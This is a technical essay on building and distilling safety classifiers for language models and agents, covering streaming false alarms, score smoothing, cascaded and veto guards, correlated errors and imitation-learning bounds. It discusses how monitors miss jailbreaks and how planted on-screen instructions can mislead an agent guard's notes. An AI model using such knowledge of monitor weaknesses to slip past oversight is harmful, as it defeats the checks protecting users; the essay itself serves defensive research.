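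*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight guards flagged a safe response at any point while it was being written. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate was between 10% and 15% on four public benchmarks and 59% on the paper's own benchmark, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The paper doesn't report how often the guard flagged safe responses when it checked them only once, at the end. However, the guard scored an F1 of 91.8% on complete responses from that benchmark, which would be compatible with a 59% false positive rate only if unsafe responses outnumbered safe ones by more than three to one. Repeated checking is therefore a likely cause of many of the false alarms.

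An operator can reduce the number of checks. Yu and colleagues' own guard runs once per sentence-like chunk, about 16 times in an average 160-token response, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe responses on average. It was also trained differently from the other guards, so fewer checks may explain only part of the improvement. *PGuard* (2026) describes an option to score once every few tokens, because risks usually appear across phrases or passages.

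Averaging the scores has the opposite problem. Random spikes cancel out, so false alarms become rarer as a harmless response gets longer, but a short harmful passage may not raise the average enough to be flagged. If harmful tokens score 0.95, harmless ones score 0.02, and the threshold is 0.5, a harmful passage of 50 tokens is enough to flag a response of 90 tokens. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the same passage is just as dangerous, but the average is only 0.07.

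Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) use a compromise in *HaloGuard 2.0*. Their English guard flags a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. They required the rule to be able to catch harmful answers of one to three tokens. Rules that need a long run of high scores can't catch such short answers, but still perform well on benchmarks because benchmarks rarely include them. Their multilingual guard requires three consecutive tokens at 0.675 or above, so it can't flag responses shorter than three tokens.

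Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, averages over a short window instead of the whole response. The average is over logits, which are scores before conversion to probabilities. If z(t) is the probe's logit at token t and M is the window length, the smoothed logit is

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M.

The researchers used a window of M = 16 tokens. If harmless tokens have a logit of −4 (a probability of about 2%) and one token spikes to +6 (99.8%), the smoothed logit is −3.4 (about 3%), so the spike has almost no effect. It takes seven such tokens in a window to push the smoothed probability above 50%. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, more attacks got through when the window was much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens.

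Cunningham and colleagues used this window in training. In deployment, they replaced it with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value, so the system has to store only one number. The system still stops the response the first time the smoothed score crosses the threshold, so false alarms still increase with response length, but more slowly than without smoothing.

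Cunningham and colleagues also took into account in training that one false alarm blocks the rest of a response. The labels covered whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those openings a low score. The researchers instead weighted each position in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), with the constant τ set to 1. Positions that look harmless then have little effect on training, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

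The rule for flagging a whole conversation also affects the number of false alarms. If each harmless turn has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, 63% of harmless 200-turn conversations contain at least one flag, but only 8% contain three or more. Requiring three flags therefore causes far fewer false alarms, but it lets a single harmful turn through. It also helps little if the false alarms are concentrated in a few conversations. Thresholds also don't transfer easily between datasets. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested a rule that accumulates risk over a conversation and found that, with a threshold from one benchmark, it flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample of real chats.

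### Two stages

Two classifiers can be combined in a cascade, which blocks an input only if both flag it, or in a veto arrangement, where either can block an input on its own. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of harmful inputs that the two classifiers would miss if each saw every input, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of harmless inputs that they would flag.

| | Cascade: both must flag | Veto: either can block |
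|---|---|---|
| Misses, in general | m₁ + m₂ − P(both miss) | P(both miss) |
| Misses, if independent | m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ | m₁m₂ |
| False alarms, in general | P(both flag) | f₁ + f₂ − P(both flag) |
| False alarms, if independent | f₁f₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ |

A cascade therefore never misses less than the worse of its two stages, and a veto never raises fewer false alarms than the worse of its two classifiers. If two classifiers make an error with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, the probability that both make it is

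p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula for veto systems. They point out that it applies only if both classifiers judge the same input, and some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one sees it. In a stack of seven safeguards, combining rates measured one at a time predicted that the system would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the measured figure was 83%.

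Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether classifiers of agent actions fail independently. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed the same 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

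These results favour combining different kinds of classifier in a veto arrangement, but similar kinds in a cascade, where both classifiers must flag an action. In a cascade, the two judges would miss 10.5 + 10.5 − 5.2 = 15.8% of the dangerous actions, while the rules and a judge would miss about 22.6%. A cascade misses fewer actions in total when its two stages miss more of the same ones.

Yang's 1.3% is based on only seven actions, and he says the data don't establish independence. No attacker adapted to the classifiers. The rules alone missed 52.9% of the actions in the one set their developers had not tuned them for.

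Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade without a probe. A small language model checked every exchange and escalated about 10% to a model roughly three times its size. They set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which keeps m₁ small but makes f₁ high. The small model used about 77% of the cascade's compute because it needed about a third as much per exchange as the larger model but ran on about ten times as many exchanges.

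This cascade refused 0.036% of production queries, compared with 0.038% for a single large classifier that checked everything. If the two stages had erred independently, escalating 10% of harmless traffic should have cut refusals to about 0.004%. The small difference suggests that the small model escalates nearly everything the large one would refuse. The comparison is rough, because the cascade's large classifier was a newer model and some refusals were presumably correct, so both stages should agree on those. But it suggests that this cascade saved computing without reducing false alarms much.

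Correlation coefficients can make this kind of overlap look like near-independence. With flag rates of 10% and 0.038%, and 0.036% of queries flagged by both, the correlation is only about 0.055, but the highest possible with such unequal rates is about 0.058.

The production version, with a probe in front, escalates about 5.5% of traffic but flags only 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges go through. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier −4, the result is +0.4, which still leans towards unsafe. The larger classifier therefore can't always overrule the probe, and the cascade formulas hold only approximately. The researchers combined the scores because the probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Lower correlation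 helps here because averaging lets a strong signal from one classifier make up for a weak signal from the other.

The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. At 0.05% per query, up to 0.25% of five-query conversations would contain a refusal. The two systems also protected different models and enforced different rules. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the rebuilt previous system refused 0.073% of production queries, so the production cascade's 0.05% is a reduction of about a third. The cascade without a probe refused slightly fewer queries, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing.

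A distilled student can also screen inputs for its own teacher, which then judges only what the student flags. The final verdict differs from the teacher's only when the student passes something the teacher would have flagged. In the running example, the expected number of such misses in a session of 200 decisions would be at most one. Lowering the student's threshold makes them rarer but sends more traffic to the teacher.

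## When a verdict changes what the classifier sees next

In most deployments, a classifier's verdict triggers an action, and users and agents respond to it. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user may ask again in different words, perhaps adding a defensive explanation that makes the message look more suspicious. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the user can ask follow-up questions that a refusal would have prevented. In both cases, the classifier next judges a message it would not have seen if its first verdict had been correct.

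A guard's verdicts also change what it sees next when it monitors an agent. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) distilled Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash into a 2-billion-parameter guard that checks each action an agent proposes on a phone. When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and continues with the task. On 110 tasks with malicious content planted on the screen, the guard cut the number of fully successful attacks from 13 to 3. It also raised the number of completed tasks from 48 to 58, so its blocks seem to have helped the agent complete tasks more often than they prevented it from doing so.

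A classifier can also affect its own later inputs directly. The phone guard sees only the current screen and up to three earlier steps, so it writes a short note of what the user has authorised and what the agent has done, and reads that note at the next step. If it records a malicious on-screen instruction as something the user authorised, its later verdicts will be based on a false record. The note still helps on balance. In one comparison, the guard stopped 82.8% of violating actions with the note and 72.8% without it, and it blocked at least one action in 20.5% of harmless tasks with the note and 35.7% without it.

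*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect does not depend on model size, but it disappears when models reason before answering. The task was a long series of simple lookups and additions. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced the effect, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older information. Safety decisions often depend on it, so a classifier that reads its own earlier flags can't always discard them.

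### Distillation as imitation learning

Imitation learning has standard terms for this situation. The state is everything the classifier reads before a decision, including the conversation so far, the proposed action and any notes. The action is the classifier's verdict. The user or agent then responds, which produces the next state. The teacher is the expert, and training a student on the teacher's recorded decisions by ordinary supervised learning is called behaviour cloning.

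With feedback, how often the student and teacher disagree can depend on which model makes the decisions. Let ε be the disagreement rate in sessions where the teacher makes every decision, and ε′ the rate in sessions where the student does. The two rates are equal without feedback, because the inputs are the same whichever model decides. When there is feedback, ε′ can be much larger than ε, because the student's mistakes can lead to inputs that never occur under the teacher.

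### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from a student's errors can grow with the square of the session length. Suppose each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, and the teacher and student each run a copy of the same session, with the same user and the same chance events. If the teacher always gives the same verdict on the same input, the copies are identical until the student's verdict first differs from the teacher's.

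Let ε₁ be the probability that the student disagrees on the first decision of a teacher-run session, ε₂ the probability for the second, and so on. By the union bound,

P(a disagreement by decision t) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ.

Before the first disagreement, the student costs nothing extra. From that point on, assume the worst, which is that every decision costs 1 more than it would have under the teacher. The expected extra cost at decision t is then at most the sum above. Over T decisions, ε₁ counts T times, ε₂ counts T − 1 times, and the last one counts once, so

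extra cost ≤ Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

The first T in T² comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the second from the number of decisions that the mistake can spoil. Early disagreements can therefore do the most damage. The argument holds even when a small change in an input has a large effect, so it applies to safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

Suppose that a student disagrees independently on 0.5% of decisions and that its first disagreement makes every later verdict wrong. The expected number of wrong verdicts is then

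T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)^T]/ε,

which is about 74 for a session of 200 decisions. If errors had no effect on later inputs, the expected number would be 1.

| Decisions in session | Wrong verdicts if errors don't affect later inputs | Wrong verdicts if the first error spoils the rest | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 74 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 802 | 5,000 |

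A session can't have more wrong verdicts than decisions, so the bound is uninformative once T²ε reaches T, that is, when ε is at least 1/T. In the running example, ε is exactly 1/T. To guarantee at most one extra wrong verdict in 200 decisions, an operator would need a disagreement rate of at most one in 40,000. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take about 120,000 inputs, randomly sampled from teacher-run sessions, with no disagreements.

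The worst case for two possible verdicts can be milder, because a second mistake may undo the first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which each prediction depends on the previous one. With two possible outputs, each new mistake switches the sequence from right to wrong or back again. The expected number of wrong outputs is

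T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2,

or about 57 in the running example. For small ε it still grows with the square of T, so having only two verdicts doesn't prevent compounding.

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) limits how far the student's inputs can move away from the teacher's in sessions without a fixed end, where each decision counts γ times as much as the one before. The total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, weighted in the same way, is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the disagreement rate. A γ of 0.995 corresponds roughly to a session of 200 decisions. At that value, a disagreement rate of 0.5% gives a limit of 0.995, and since a distance of 1 would mean that the two models never see the same inputs, even this low rate barely restricts which inputs the student will meet.

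The bound is looser if the teacher's verdicts are partly random, as they are when a guard model samples its answer. For this case, Syed and Schapire prove a bound in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* that has 2√ε in place of ε. When ε is 0.5%, 2√ε is about 28 times larger. The larger term allows for a student that always picks the teacher's most likely verdict and so loses the variation in the teacher's decisions.

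### Recovering from a mistake

Most errors don't make every later verdict wrong. Suppose that after an error, each later decision has a 10% chance of returning the session to normal. The expected number of wrong verdicts in the running example then falls from 74 to about 9. With a 50% chance it is about 2, and with a 1% chance about 46. The speed of recovery can therefore matter as much as the disagreement rate.

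Ross and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong verdict can cause if the teacher makes every decision after it. Now replace the teacher with the student one decision at a time, starting from the beginning of the session. Each replacement matters only if the two models disagree at that point, and then it adds at most u. Adding up the T replacements gives

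extra cost ≤ uTε′.

If u stays small however long the session is, the problem is called recoverable, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to session length. The bound uses ε′, the rate on the student's own inputs, so a low rate in teacher-run sessions is not enough. With u = 5 and ε′ = 0.5%, the extra cost over 200 decisions is at most 5. If ε′ is 2%, the limit rises to 20.

An operator who cares only about the number of disagreements doesn't need u, because the average number is T × ε′, and ε′ already includes any compounding. In the worst case above, where one mistake spoils the rest of the session, ε is 0.5% but ε′ is 37%, so measuring agreement while the teacher is in charge would miss nearly all of the problem.

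Recoverability can change within one task. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $30 to Daniel, but the agent selects the wrong recipient at step 6 and confirms the payment at step 9. If the guard allows step 6, it can still prevent the loss by blocking step 9. If it allows step 9 as well, the money is gone. That is a serious error, but it needn't make later decisions any worse. Leaking a password could cause further harm at every later step, because an attacker might use it for the rest of the session. Since u is the maximum over all the situations the student can reach, one such case is enough to make it large.

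False alarms are often easier to recover from because the agent can usually retry, as in Claude Code. Recovery would be harder if the refusal stayed in the context and made the classifier more likely to flag everything that followed.

### Letting the teacher label the student's sessions

Behaviour cloning never shows the student how to recover, because the training data contain only situations that the teacher got into. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

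1. The teacher runs some sessions, and a first student learns from its recorded decisions.
2. The student runs new sessions, and the teacher labels every input that comes up.
3. A new student learns from all the data collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the operator keeps the student that performs best on validation data.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one student disagrees with the teacher on its own inputs at a rate of at most ε_N plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single student could reach on the inputs from all the rounds. The extra cost is then at most uTε_N plus a constant, if there are enough rounds for the given u. The guarantee assumes a training loss with a single well-defined minimum (strong convexity), which neural networks generally lack. It also doesn't make ε_N small, so a student too weak to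 copy the teacher will still make mistakes.

In a racing game, a student that learned only from a human driver's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student stopped falling off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a student that learned only from the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data had no examples of getting away from one.

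The researchers' third test was closer to classification. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for each letter to help with the next. It recognised 82% of letters when it treated each one separately, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter as an input, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain was modest, and the researchers point out that the previous guess was only a small part of each input. A safety classifier that reads a long conversation plus one earlier verdict may be in a similar position, but one that relies on its own notes is more exposed to its earlier mistakes.

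DAgger suits distillation well in one respect, because the expert is a model and can label thousands of the student's sessions, although this takes computing power. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) traces on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades the student's own outputs, back to DAgger. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared on-policy distillation with training on the teacher's outputs, using chat models with 1.7 billion parameters. On-policy distillation passed on more of the teacher's resistance to attacks, while training on the teacher's outputs could leave the student less resistant than ordinary safety training did.

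For a classifier, though, "on-policy" can mean two things. The student may write its own explanation for a verdict on a fixed input, or it may run a session in which its verdicts affect later inputs. Only the second addresses feedback. *PlanGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for robots' plans, uses the first. It notes that the teacher's guidance covers only what the student writes, so a student strongly biased toward the wrong verdict rarely gets guidance on an explanation for the right one. The guard's training therefore includes complete answers written by the teacher for those cases.

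Zhang and colleagues partly address the second meaning. After distillation, they trained their guard further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions instead of copying the teacher. The guard replayed episodes while reading the notes it had written itself, including any mistakes in them. The rewards came from records of what each action had done, not from the teacher's labels. The share of violating actions that the guard stopped rose from 71.4% to 76.2%, and the share of violations for which it stepped in too early fell from 11.0% to 5.2%. A second guard, built on a different model, also stepped in too early less often, but it allowed more violating actions (30.0%, up from 22.8%). The experiment introduced the new rewards and the self-written notes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the change.

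### A bound that doesn't worsen with session length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the usual analysis of behaviour cloning was too pessimistic in some conditions. The quadratic bound from that analysis had made behaviour cloning look unsuitable for long sessions for more than a decade. Their method trains on n whole sessions run by the teacher and minimises the log loss summed over all the decisions in each session. Log loss is the standard loss for training a classifier on hard labels.

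Their analysis compares whole sessions instead of separate decisions. For two probability distributions P and Q, the squared Hellinger distance is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where x runs over all possible outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. Here, each outcome is a complete session, with every input and verdict. If both models give fixed verdicts, D² is simply twice the probability that a session contains at least one disagreement. Call that probability ρ. In the running example, ρ is 63% and D² is 1.27.

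The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that training chooses among |Π| possible students, one of which copies the teacher exactly. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the student it finds has D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The session length doesn't appear in this formula.
2. If the teacher's verdicts are fixed, ρ is at most 4D².
3. The value of ρ is the same whether the teacher or the student runs the session, because the two versions are identical up to the first disagreement.
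4. If no session can cost more than R, the student's extra cost is at most Rρ.

Together, these steps lead to the bound

extra cost ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The third step avoids the usual difficulty because the probability that a session contains any disagreement can't differ much between the student's inputs and the teacher's, even though the disagreement rate per decision can.

If R is fixed, the bound doesn't grow with session length. If every decision can add 1 to the total loss, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, compared with T² in the older analysis. An operator can sometimes lower R by limiting what happens in a session. For example, Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks per session caps the number of false blocks but not the number of missed dangerous actions.

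A disagreement rate of 0.5% can still be harmful despite this result. In the running example, Rρ is 200 × 0.63, or about 127, which is consistent with the 74 wrong verdicts calculated above. With a cap of 20, Rρ falls to about 13. Foster and colleagues show that collecting more teacher-run sessions lowers ρ at a rate that doesn't depend on the sessions' length.

They also prove that DAgger can't improve on this in general. For some problems with only two possible students, no method can shrink the performance gap between student and teacher faster than T/n, even if the teacher labels the student's own sessions and mistakes are easy to recover from. DAgger can still help in particular cases, such as when the teacher's behaviour is hard to copy at first but easy to correct later, or when the student uses separate parameters for each step.

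### Checking the assumptions

Safety classifiers often learn from separate labelled prompts, as the students of da Cruz Filho and colleagues did, and none of those prompts depended on an earlier verdict. The assumptions behind the new bound fit such a student unevenly:

| Assumption | A student trained on separate prompts |
|---|---|
| Some setting of its parameters reproduces the teacher exactly (realizability) | Doubtful if the student is much smaller than the teacher |
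| It uses the same parameters for every decision | Yes |
| The total cost of a session has a limit, R | Depends on the deployment; without a special limit, R = T |
| It learns from whole sessions run by the teacher | No |
| The teacher's verdicts are fixed | Yes, unless the teacher samples them |
| Training minimises the log loss | Roughly, but extra weight on rare hazards changes what the student learns |

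The most serious problem is that n in the bound counts sessions, and the CPU study has none. One could treat each prompt as a session with a single decision, but the theorem's bound would then cover only one decision. Extending it to 200 decisions brings back the quadratic bound, and even that requires the prompts to resemble those that would arise in teacher-run sessions.

Recorded sessions don't automatically solve this. Zhang and colleagues trained their guard on 21,605 steps from 2,239 sessions, with labels from the teacher. But the teacher didn't control those sessions. The researchers let the agent complete harmful actions to record the effects, whereas a teacher in control would have tried to stop it. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent monitor trained on recorded sessions. The run continues to the next recorded action if the monitor allows the current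 one, and ends if the monitor asks a question or stops the agent, so the monitor never learns what an agent does after a block. It learns from its false alarms by writing rules about when a suspicious-looking action is harmless, but it doesn't learn from the consequences of those false alarms.

To meet the assumption, an operator could have the teacher make the blocking decisions in a sample of live sessions and record everything that happened, including how users and agents responded to being blocked. This would cost more than labelling prompts, but it would provide the right data for measuring ε.

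Turning scores into verdicts causes less trouble. The theorem covers a student that picks its verdict at random according to its score. If the operator uses a threshold of 0.5 instead, the student disagrees with the teacher only when it gave the teacher's verdict a probability of 0.5 or less. A random pick would have disagreed at least half the time in those cases, so the threshold can at most double ρ, however long the session is. With a threshold of 0.9 for flagging, ρ can grow by a factor of up to 10, because a student that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.89 would still pass the input.

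Small imperfections in training matter more when the student is trained to minimise the number of mistakes than when it is trained with the log loss. Foster and colleagues show that minimising mistakes can achieve the same result as the log loss, but only if the student matches every recorded decision. If it misses a small fraction of them, the extra cost can grow by R × T times that fraction. With the log loss, the extra cost grows by only R times the shortfall. However, this shortfall is a total for the session, so if the student is slightly off at every decision, the shortfall also grows with session length and much of the log loss's advantage disappears.

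### Steady performance and accelerating divergence

Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training student networks to copy expert networks. Student and expert had the same architecture, so an exact copy was possible. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same however long the task ran. The first two tasks ran for 50 to 500 steps. In one, a simulated figure had to walk, and the gap between student and expert barely changed with the number of steps. In the other, the Atari game *Beamrider*, the gap shrank slightly as the number of steps grew, possibly because longer sessions contain more training data.

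Two other tasks, closing a series of brackets in the correct order and steering a car around obstacles, got harder for the student as they got longer. The gap between student and expert grew clearly in the bracket task and slightly in the driving task. The researchers attribute this to the expert's behaviour becoming more complex. The size of the expert networks' parameters, a rough measure of complexity, did increase with length, especially for brackets. A classifier could face the same difficulty if its 200th decision requires combining much more information than its first.

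Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, found a pattern that looks very different in small language models trained to solve problems with tools, such as a program that runs code. The student models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher had 4 billion. At each step of 800 sampled sessions, they measured how much the student's and teacher's probabilities for the student's own words differed. The difference grew gradually when the models reasoned only in text, but its growth accelerated sharply after wrong tool calls. A wrong call puts a misleading result into the context, and everything that follows builds on it.

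These findings are compatible because the bound by Foster and colleagues, which concerns the average loss over all sessions, already counts the full loss R for any session in which student and teacher disagree. The bound therefore holds however quickly the two models diverge after an error, which is what Zhong and colleagues measured. If only 1% of sessions contain a disagreement, the average extra loss is at most 1% of R.

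The conditions also differed. The students in the horizon experiments could match their experts and learned from sessions the experts had run. Zhong and colleagues' students were much smaller than their teacher and were still learning, so they made many wrong tool calls. When more sessions leave the teacher's path, accelerating divergence affects the average more.

Their work also shows a weakness in DAgger, which relies on the teacher to give good labels in every situation the student reaches. In sessions with wrong tool calls, the teacher's own predictions became more uncertain and less stable at later steps, probably because it would rarely have reached such situations itself. Zhong and colleagues therefore reduced the teacher's influence at steps where the difference between the two models had grown. If d₁ is the difference at the first step and dₖ the difference at step k, the teacher's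 signal at step k gets a weight of about d₁/dₖ, up to a maximum. A step with twice the initial difference counts about half as much, and the weight rises again if the difference shrinks. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised average scores on four benchmarks from 20.0 to 24.2 for the smaller student and from 36.3 to 43.0 for the larger one.

The same remedy could be risky for a safety classifier. Inputs on which student and teacher differ sharply may be confused inputs that result from an earlier mistake, but they may also be attacks that the student has not learned to recognise. Giving all of them less weight would protect the student from bad labels on the confused inputs, but it would also keep the student from learning from useful labels on the attacks. Correct labels from another source, such as human reviewers or Zhang, Li and Chen's records of what each action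 did, would help to tell the two apart.

How much of this applies to a classifier also depends on what it writes into its own context. The models that Zhong and colleagues studied produce long chains of text and tool results and reread all of it at the next step. A classifier that outputs only a verdict affects its next input mainly through how the user or agent responds. The phone guard, which keeps running notes, falls between the two, but its published results don't show whether its error rate rises after its first mistake in a session.

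## When the student is too small to copy the teacher

The bound that doesn't worsen with session length assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. A student with 66 million parameters is unlikely to have such a setting when its teacher has 8 billion. The problem is then misspecified, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of misspecification. They write mainly about language models that predict one token at a time, but they prove most of their theorems for imitation learning in general, so those results also cover sequences of verdicts.

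When both models give fixed verdicts, the extra loss is still at most Rρ, where R is the largest loss possible in a session and ρ is the probability that the session contains a disagreement. An operator can estimate ρ by testing the finished student on new teacher-run sessions, but ρ is no longer guaranteed to shrink towards zero as the training data grow.

"Misspecification" can also mean that the teacher itself is wrong. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes a model in which students match a faulty teacher as closely as before while their true error rises.

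### Competing with the best available student

A more modest goal is to find a student nearly as good as the best one available. Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between the sessions a student would produce and those the teacher would produce, and let D²_best be the smallest value that any setting of the student's parameters can reach. An agnostic guarantee, which doesn't assume realizability, has the form

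D²(trained student) ≤ C × D²_best + statistical error.

The statistical error shrinks towards zero as the number of training sessions grows, but more data don't reduce C, the approximation factor. If C is 1, training with enough data finds the best available student. If C is 10, it may return a student whose squared distance from the teacher is ten times that of the best one.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that when training uses the log loss, C grows at least in proportion to session length, T. With fixed verdicts, D² is twice ρ, so C also limits how many times more sessions contain a disagreement than with the best student. Ignoring constants, if C is 200, the guarantee is uninformative unless the best student disagrees with the teacher in fewer than one session in 200. If each session has 200 decisions and disagreements are independent, that is about one decision in 40,000.

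### How log loss picks the wrong student

The proof uses an example with only two possible students. In safety terms, the example has three types of session. In most sessions, both students match the teacher exactly. A small share s are attack sessions, in which the teacher flags every decision. A larger share, s × T × log W (where W is at least 2), are harmless medical sessions, in which the teacher passes every decision.

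- Student A matches the teacher except in attack sessions, where it gives "unsafe" a probability of only 1/W at every decision.
- Student B matches the teacher except at the first decision of a medical session, where it gives "unsafe" a probability of 1/5.

The log loss adds a penalty of −log p for each decision, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's verdict. Student A incurs a penalty at all T decisions of an attack session, so its average penalty per session is s × T × log W. Student B incurs one penalty per medical session, and its average is s × T × log W × log(5/4), or about 22% of student A's. Training therefore produces student B, and more data doesn't change that.

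If the students draw their verdicts at random according to their scores, student A's verdict differs from the teacher's in at most a share s of sessions. Student B's differs in a fifth of medical sessions, which is a share s × T × log W / 5 of all sessions. The best student thus has distance D²_best (ε² in the paper) from the teacher, while minimizing log loss selects a student whose distance grows like T × D²_best, up to a constant.

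With a threshold of 0.5, student B's score of 0.2 would produce the right verdict and the problem would disappear, but a slightly worse score would bring it back. Suppose each session has 200 decisions, 0.1% of sessions are attacks, and 15% are medical. Student A gives every decision in an attack session a score of 0.4, and student B gives the first decision in a medical session a score of 0.55.

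| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per session | 0.183 | 0.120 |
| Sessions with at least one disagreement | 0.1% | 15% |
| Disagreements per 1,000 sessions, if verdicts don't affect later inputs | 200 | 150 |
| Disagreements per 1,000 sessions, if the first one makes every later verdict wrong | 200 | 30,000 |

Student B still has the lower log loss. In sessions of up to 130 decisions, student A would have had the lower loss, because its penalty grows with session length and student B's doesn't.

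The last two rows of the table show that student B is the better choice if an operator only records the verdicts, since it disagrees with the teacher less often, but far worse if an early mistake can spoil the rest of a session. The growth of C is therefore a concern for classifiers whose verdicts affect later inputs, such as one that blocks an agent's actions or reads its own notes. For isolated requests from unrelated users, each session has only one decision, so errors cannot grow with session length.

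The distance D² also doesn't distinguish between kinds of student error. Student A lets an entire attack through, while student B wrongly blocks the start of a harmless conversation. Many operators would prefer student B if users could easily recover from the false alarm.

### Scores near zero

Log loss has no upper limit, so minimizing it can select an arbitrarily bad student. If student A gives "unsafe" a probability of one in a million throughout attack sessions, its average penalty rises to 2.76 per session. A student that gave the teacher's verdict a probability of only 10% at the start of every session, and matched the teacher afterwards, would have a penalty of 2.30. Training would therefore select the second student, even though student A matches the teacher in 99.9% of sessions. This can also happen with isolated verdicts, because a student's loss is infinite if it gives zero probability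 to the teacher's verdict on even one training example.

The damage is limited if the teacher's probability for any verdict is never more than W times the student's. Rohatgi and colleagues show that C is then at most about T log W / δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If a student's scores always stay between 0.01 and 0.99, W is at most 100, so log W is at most 4.6.

The division by δ reflects a real weakness, because in a small dataset one rare session can carry enough penalty to change which student is chosen. To fix this, the researchers train several students on separate parts of the data and compare them on the remainder by a more robust method, which removes δ from the factor and leaves about T log W.

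The teacher's probabilities can remove W as well. Let q be the probability that the teacher gave to its recorded verdict. The smoothed loss for one decision is

−log[(1 − λ)p + λq],

with λ = 1/(T²n) for n training sessions. However close p is to zero, this penalty can't exceed the teacher's own, −log q, by more than log(1/λ). The approximation factor becomes about T log(Tn), again divided by δ unless the operator also uses the comparison method.

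With 10,000 sessions of 200 decisions each, log(Tn) is 14.5, so smoothing gives a worse bound than keeping scores between 0.01 and 0.99. But smoothing doesn't require the student's scores to stay within such a range.

### The barrier for per-step objectives

The smoothed objective is still a sum of one penalty per decision. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective of this form can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than T, even with unlimited data.

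In the proof, the teacher always gives the same secret sequence of T verdicts. The student has separate parameters for each decision, and choosing them amounts to guessing the entire sequence. At each decision, the student gives the verdict at that position in its current guess. With every guess, the student also fails in one starting context out of 2^T, and that context is different for each guess.

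The best student uses the correct sequence at every decision, so it fails in only one context. A per-step method must choose its guess for the fifth decision after seeing only the first five verdicts. The sixth verdict contradicts that guess half the time, and the method must then switch to another. After T decisions, it has used about T/2 different guesses and fails in about T/2 contexts.

This barrier is less worrying in practice than it sounds. In the proof, the best student's distance is about 2^−T for T decisions. For 200 decisions that is roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and a hundred times that is still negligible. Real classifiers also use the same parameters for every decision. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a real student will be far from the best one available. The example with two students is more troubling because its distances are large enough to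 matter.

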